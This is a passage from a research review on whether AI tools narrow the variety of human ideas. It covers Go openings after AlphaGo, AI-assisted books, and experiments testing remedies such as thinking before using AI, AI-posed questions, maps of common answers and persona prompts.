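In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, with moves that many experts had considered weak. According to the review by Youngblood and colleagues, many people expected the standard openings to disappear. Shin and colleagues found in 2023 that professionals had begun to leave known sequences earlier and more often. Their play also improved, and direct copying of AlphaGo did not explain the change. Professionals had begun to reconsider which arrangements of stones were strong.

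Bret Beheim's 2025 analysis of four centuries of Go openings found that superhuman programs caused only a modest, short-lived disruption. Openings were most varied when the number of players was neither very small nor very large. Variety peaked in the early 1980s, then declined as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. This consolidation was under way decades before AlphaGo, so comparing only the years just before and after 2016 could lead researchers to blame the programs for a trend they did not start.

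The early novelty and the long decline in variety are compatible. In an invented example, players use ten openings equally often, so two random games share an opening 10 per cent of the time. A program then makes a new opening popular, and 60 per cent of games use it, with the rest spread evenly over the old ten. Most games are now novel, but two random games share an opening about 38 per cent of the time.

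Players also find out whether an opening works, so converging on a good one might be the right choice rather than a loss of imagination. Fashion might also explain the convergence, since professionals have always followed the strongest players of their time and may now follow AI programs instead. Players seek out these programs and study them for hours, so their exposure is not passive.

### Books, papers and speech

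Published work has no rule against using AI-generated text. Reimers and Waldfogel, cited by Youngblood and colleagues, estimate that the share of new books written with AI help rose from almost nothing in 2022 to more than half in 2025. New releases on Amazon roughly tripled, and their average quality fell. But the extra books included enough moderately good ones to raise consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by about 7 per cent.

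This reverses the result of the story experiments, in which the average story improved while the collection narrowed. The experiments gave AI to a fixed group of writers. In the book market, AI also lets people publish who would not otherwise have finished a book, or publish far more often, so average quality can fall even if no established author writes worse. If releases tripled and at least half used AI, the number of books written without it may have grown, to at most about one and a half times the earlier total.

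The estimate measures quality and value, not variety. Variety may be lower, because plot elements recur much more often across stories by language models than across stories by people. But adding model-written work can make a collection more uniform even if nobody imitates anything.

The product ideas that Terwiesch and colleagues collected give a sense of the size of this effect. Two students' ideas had an average similarity of 0.221 and two GPT-4 ideas 0.414. Assume that a student's idea and a GPT-4 idea have a similarity of 0.30. In a collection with a share a of AI ideas, the average similarity is

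(1 − a)² × 0.221 + 2a(1 − a) × 0.30 + a² × 0.414

If a tenth of the ideas come from GPT-4, the average similarity rises to 0.24, and if half do, it rises to 0.31, even though the students' own ideas haven't changed. If the similarity between the students' ideas and GPT-4's were lower, say 0.15, adding AI ideas would at first make the collection slightly more varied and would narrow it only once they made up a large share. Comparing published work from before and after ChatGPT therefore isn't enough to tell whether people's own ideas have changed.

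Changes in length can also distort such a comparison, as Liu and Shu found on two Stack Exchange sites. The mix of writers may change too. If people who once answered easy questions on a site now ask a chatbot instead, the remaining answers come from different people on different subjects, and could become more or less similar to one another.

De Freitas and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* paper by Hao and three colleagues as evidence that AI narrows the range of solutions a field explores. Its title states that AI tools expand scientists' impact but contract the focus of science. Scientists could, however, converge on the same topics without copying ideas from AI. Tools that learn from data are more useful where data are plentiful, so researchers who adopt them have a reason to choose the same well-documented topics. A chatbot that suggests the same hypothesis to many people would also narrow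 a field, and counting topics alone can't distinguish the two causes.

To find influence on people themselves, researchers need work that people produced without the tool. Unscripted speech comes close. Yakura and colleagues, whose experiment on borrowed chatbot words was described earlier, also studied recorded academic talks on YouTube and found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", became more common after its release. Some speakers may have read from scripts that ChatGPT had edited, and others may have picked up a fashionable word from colleagues. The experiment makes direct influence more believable, but people can change their vocabulary without changing their ideas.

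De Freitas and colleagues go further and argue that widespread AI use narrows an industry's ideas even when human designers use AI output only as examples. But the laboratory studies they cite, including Doshi and Hauser's story experiment, gave people AI ideas to use in their own submissions. The tyre experiment is closer to the case where people only read AI output, and it suggests that reading AI examples leads to more varied ideas than reading human examples does.

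### How much AI material people read

The effect of passive exposure should also depend on the dose, meaning the share of the examples people see that come from AI. In the tyre experiment, the low dose of two AI examples in six did not reliably change how varied the chains became. The figure for books is more than half, but it is a share of new titles, whether or not anyone reads them. Readers spend most of their time on a small fraction of titles, many of them years old, so the dose they get from books may be lower.

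One AI-written summary at the top of a page of search results may reach more people than all the pages below it, so the share of pages, books or posts written by AI doesn't measure how much of what people read is written by AI. The summary's ideas may come from human writers, but the model selects and phrases them. Such a summary might count as human material in a study of ideas and as AI material in a study of style, a distinction that any single figure for "AI content" leaves out.

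The chain formula from the theory section gives a rough idea of how much the dose matters. The table shows how far people's average moves towards the AI's in the long run if people and the AI start one unit apart. The weight of 0.25 comes from the story experiment, and a weight of 0.8 represents people who follow examples closely.

| Share of examples from AI | Shift if the weight on examples is 0.25 | Shift if the weight is 0.8 |
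|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 33% | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.67 |

At the lower weight, a reader who gets a tenth of their examples from AI would move only 3 per cent of the way towards the AI, a shift that would be hard to detect in studies of published writing. The same exposure would matter a good deal to people who follow examples closely and pass them on. The weights in open-ended tasks seem to be mostly low, so modest exposure to varied AI text should change people's ideas much less than using AI to write does.

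AI-written text may also influence readers more than its share of the available text would suggest, even if that share is very small. Youngblood and colleagues point out that people respond to how common a position seems, and that recommendation systems can make a rare view look like the majority's by showing it repeatedly. If a feed shows a reader the same AI-written suggestion from ten accounts, the reader may take it for the independent opinion of ten people. Asch's line experiments suggest that this could strengthen its influence, because participants conformed more often when three people opposed them than when one did.

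## Tested ways to keep ideas varied after people see examples

A website that shows every reader the same AI suggestion could instead show each reader a different one, or ask for the reader's own idea first. The averaging and copying models give a rough estimate of how much these changes could help. The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier comparison between AI and human examples, including a variance of 1 for unaided ideas. It adds a weight of 0.9 for people who submit an AI idea almost unchanged.

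| What people see and do | Averaging, weight 0.25 | Copying, weight 0.25 | Copying, weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees the same AI idea | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Same idea, but people follow it half as closely | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Each person sees a different AI idea | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Different ideas, followed half as closely | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

Weakening an example's influence helps most when people blend the example with their own idea, while varying the examples helps more when people copy whole ideas. Examples can't influence ideas that people write before seeing them, so those ideas keep their full variety unless people change them afterwards.

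Most remedies that researchers tried with human examples aim to weaken the examples' influence. Telling people to come up with different ideas often failed, but a five-minute break helped students in Kohn and Smith's brainstorming study. Contest organisers got slightly better ideas when they showed entrants fewer earlier entries or grouped those entries by similarity.

### Writing first, then asking the AI

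*Timing Matters* (2025) compared 30 people who used a language model from the start with 30 who thought alone before using it. The ideas of those who began with the model overlapped more with the model's own (an average score of 0.90 against 0.65, a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations). People who thought alone first also wrote more supporting ideas (5.6 against 3.9), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The diversity of the ideas did not differ reliably, but with 30 people per group the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

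The lower overlap does not prove that the model influenced people less once they saw its ideas. The ideas they wrote beforehand could not have come from the model, so these would lower the average overlap even if people borrowed just as much afterwards. A company that pools the ideas still benefits from the ones written independently.

Having people think of their own ideas before they see examples may lower quality. In Kulkarni and colleagues' experiment with human examples, people who saw the examples early drew creatures that raters found more creative. Thinking first also protects variety only if the AI doesn't then change the person's idea or suggest alternatives. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, people who wrote their own metaphors first kept almost all their variety, but the AI only explained the metaphors and never suggested others.

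### Questions, suggestions and rewriting

The two experiments in *Partnering with Generative AI* tested what happens when the AI does more than explain. In most conditions, participants wrote a short idea of their own before GPT-4.1 joined in. In the first experiment, 486 people in Britain proposed new uses for car parts such as cameras and sensors, and four experts from a carmaker's innovation department rated the ideas. The help took several forms:

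- The AI rewrote the idea once, and the participant could edit the result.
- The AI suggested three alternative ideas and then three ways to develop one of them.
- The AI offered facts about car parts and analogies from other fields, then asked questions about the idea the participant chose to develop.
- The participant chatted freely with the AI.

A fifth group had no AI. The second experiment asked 640 people for ideas for products under £40 that university students might buy, and 320 students rated the ideas. This experiment also added a group who chose among the AI's versions in two stages.

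The table shows diversity relative to a single rewrite and quality relative to people without AI, both in standard deviations. The diversity figures for free chat and two-stage rewriting come from subtracting gaps the researchers reported.

| Kind of help | Diversity, car parts | Diversity, student products | Quality, car parts | Quality, student products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rewrite | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
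| Two-stage rewriting | Not tested | 0.25 | Not tested | 0.39 |
| Suggestions | 0.27 | 1.04 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Questions | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Free chat | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.02 | −0.08 |

In both experiments, a single rewrite improved the ideas most and left them most alike. The researchers read 20 of these conversations from the first experiment and found that 90 per cent of participants had accepted the rewrite without adding anything, which corresponds to a weight close to 1 in the copying model. The ideas were also less varied than those of people without AI (an average distance of 0.309 from the centre of the group, against 0.343), although everyone had started with their own idea. Some of the lost variety may be in wording, since the AI expanded ideas of at most ten words into longer texts in its own style.

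Questions led to more varied ideas than suggestions did for car parts, by about half a standard deviation, but suggestions led to more varied ideas for student products, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The researchers propose that inventing a product makes people look for a real need, so they treat suggestions as inspiration, whereas in the car task they simply adopted them. They came up with this explanation after seeing the results, so it still needs its own test. The second experiment supports the claim that questions preserve more variety than a single rewrite, but not that they preserve more than suggestions.

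Free chat produced varied ideas, but they were no better than those of people without AI. The researchers suspect that some participants ignored the limits of the task, which makes ideas more varied but not more useful. Suggestions had a similar weakness in the product experiment, where students were least willing to buy the products that came from them.

Questions from the AI improved the quality of ideas in both experiments and kept them more varied than one AI rewrite did, but answering them took more effort. In the car experiment, participants who answered questions rated their mental effort at 60 out of 100, compared with 41 for those who received a rewrite and 57 for those without AI. In one conversation, a participant proposed using car cameras for video calls. After the AI mentioned that the cameras work in low light and infrared, the participant turned the idea into a system for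 detecting threats. A new fact prompted that change, so the benefit may not come from the questions alone.

Participants who are paid for completing a task also have little reason to improve a rewrite that already looks good. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* points out that they may accept the first suggestion just to finish quickly. People competing for a prize might edit more, which could reduce the loss of variety from rewriting.

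An interface can also get one person to consider more options. *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025) tested HAICo, an AI image tool that shows contrasting ideas on cards with small pictures before the user settles on one. Participants examined more distinct ideas with HAICo than with ChatGPT and needed fewer prompts to refine each group of similar images (1.56 versus 2.94). These results concern variety within each person's work, not across the pool of everyone's ideas.

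### Showing people which ideas are common

People can avoid common ideas more easily if they know which ones are common. *Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) describes a system that sends the same request to a language model twelve times and maps the answers, with the crowded area in yellow. A slider makes the model write further from that area, partly by penalising phrases that recur in the answers. In terms of the theory, the map is meant to weaken the pull of the common answers, or even push people away from them.

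Khan and Wester tested how people judge the system's texts, not whether the map changes what people write. Sixteen participants each read twelve finished texts, four versions for each of three tasks, and saw the map only after rating them. On a five-point scale, they rated the texts from the strongest setting more useful than ordinary output (3.60 against 3.10) and more coherent (3.92 against 3.48). They also rated them more original (3.40 against 2.85), but that difference was not quite statistically significant.

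Only four of the sixteen participants understood the yellow area before Khan and Wester explained it, and six thought it marked the best answers. A writer who made that mistake would steer towards the common ideas, so a badly labelled map could make ideas even more alike.

The slider moved the model's texts away from the common answers more than it spread them out from each other. In creative tasks, the average distance from the centre of the common answers rose from 0.27 to 0.50, while the average distance between the system's own texts rose only from 0.40 to 0.49. Across all tasks, texts at the strong setting were also less similar to the request (0.48 instead of 0.56). One participant worried that if everybody moved the slider, they might all shift from the common answers to the same neighbouring ones.

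The best evidence that such a display could help people comes from the Chicago experiment on car tyres, in which a list of common uses to avoid made students' ideas more original. The experiment scored how rare each student's ideas were, so it doesn't show whether the whole pool of ideas became more varied.

### Changing what the model supplies

A company can also make the model's ideas more varied without changing how its users work. Terwiesch and colleagues tested several ways of doing this against pools of human ideas, as did Deng and colleagues. The table shows how much of the gap in variety between the model's ordinary output and the human pool each method closed, where 100 per cent means as varied as the human ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues measured distances between embeddings of product ideas, and Deng and colleagues counted combinations of categories for fitness products.

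| Method | Terwiesch, GPT-4o | Deng, GPT-4o | Deng, gpt-5.6-sol | Deng, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting short titles, then making them more distinct | 20% | 61% | 54% | 50% |
| Personas of fitness entrepreneurs | – | 63% | 74% | 92% |
| Personas of ordinary people | 83% | 100% | 93% | 105% |
| Ordinary personas plus drafting and revising | – | 147% | 139% | 146% |
| Random design constraints | 60% | – | – | – |
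| Students choose the problem, the model solves it | 64% | – | – | – |
| Pooling four companies' models | 89% | – | – | – |

Ordinary personas worked well in every test, mainly by giving sessions different starting points. With gpt-5.6-sol, they raised the number of categories covered by the first ideas from ten sessions from 4.2 to 13.1, close to the figure for ten people.

The variety added to prompts has to be relevant to the task. When Terwiesch and colleagues put a random Shakespeare sonnet in each prompt, they closed only about 7 per cent of the gap. Stranger personas, including Martians, made the ideas less like the students', but the ideas still formed clusters, in new places. Repeated requests for bolder ideas made them less varied than GPT-4o's usual ones (0.575 against 0.679), because many of the products gained similar features, such as a scent. Like the slider, these prompts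 changed the ideas without necessarily making them more varied.

The percentages for Terwiesch and colleagues also use a favourable baseline, because GPT-4o's ordinary ideas came from long lists. When it produced one idea per session, diversity was 0.452 and the gap to the students was more than three times as large.

Having the model solve problems that students identified restores independent starting points more directly, because the variety comes from the students. Similarly, writing chains in which a person planned the story and AI did the rest kept part of the human variety.

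A company can also generate more ideas. When Terwiesch and colleagues increased GPT-4o's pool from 100 ideas to 1,000, the average distance from a student's idea to the nearest GPT-4o idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478. The most distant student idea was still 0.711 from its nearest match. The larger pool helps a company that can sort through a thousand ideas, but it doesn't help someone who reads only the first three.

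Neither team had people rate the ideas these methods produced, so the methods' effect on quality is unknown. Variety in short lists of products may not extend to longer texts. Li and colleagues cite work in which collections of model-written texts, as they grew, gained new content more slowly than collections of human writing, even when the prompts or settings encouraged variety.

Neither team showed the more varied ideas to people. The extension of Doshi and Hauser's experiment did show people varied story plots, which prevented most of the narrowing, but it tested only a single exposure.

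### Remedies over several rounds

Few of these remedies have been tested in chains, where each step builds on earlier ones. The volunteers in *Partnering with Generative AI* each submitted one idea and never saw anyone else's. The chains run by Ashkinaze and colleagues come closest to testing varied AI examples over time. Li and colleagues followed a human plan through five further AI steps, and they note that earlier studies had rarely examined whether a person's contribution survives such steps.

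The averaging model suggests that weakening an example's influence would keep ideas in a chain more varied than varying the AI's ideas would. When the example has a weight of 0.5, replacing two-thirds of the human examples with fresh AI ideas raises the long-run variance only from 0.33 to 0.41, while halving the weight raises it to 0.60. An AI that asks questions might lower the weight, but it would have to do so for each new person in the chain.

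A remedy that works while people have the AI may not help them afterwards. *Partnering with Generative AI* cites an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which people who saw prepared lists of AI ideas did better during the exercise but could do worse when they later worked without help. The study that found lasting similarity a month after students stopped using ChatGPT did not test a remedy.
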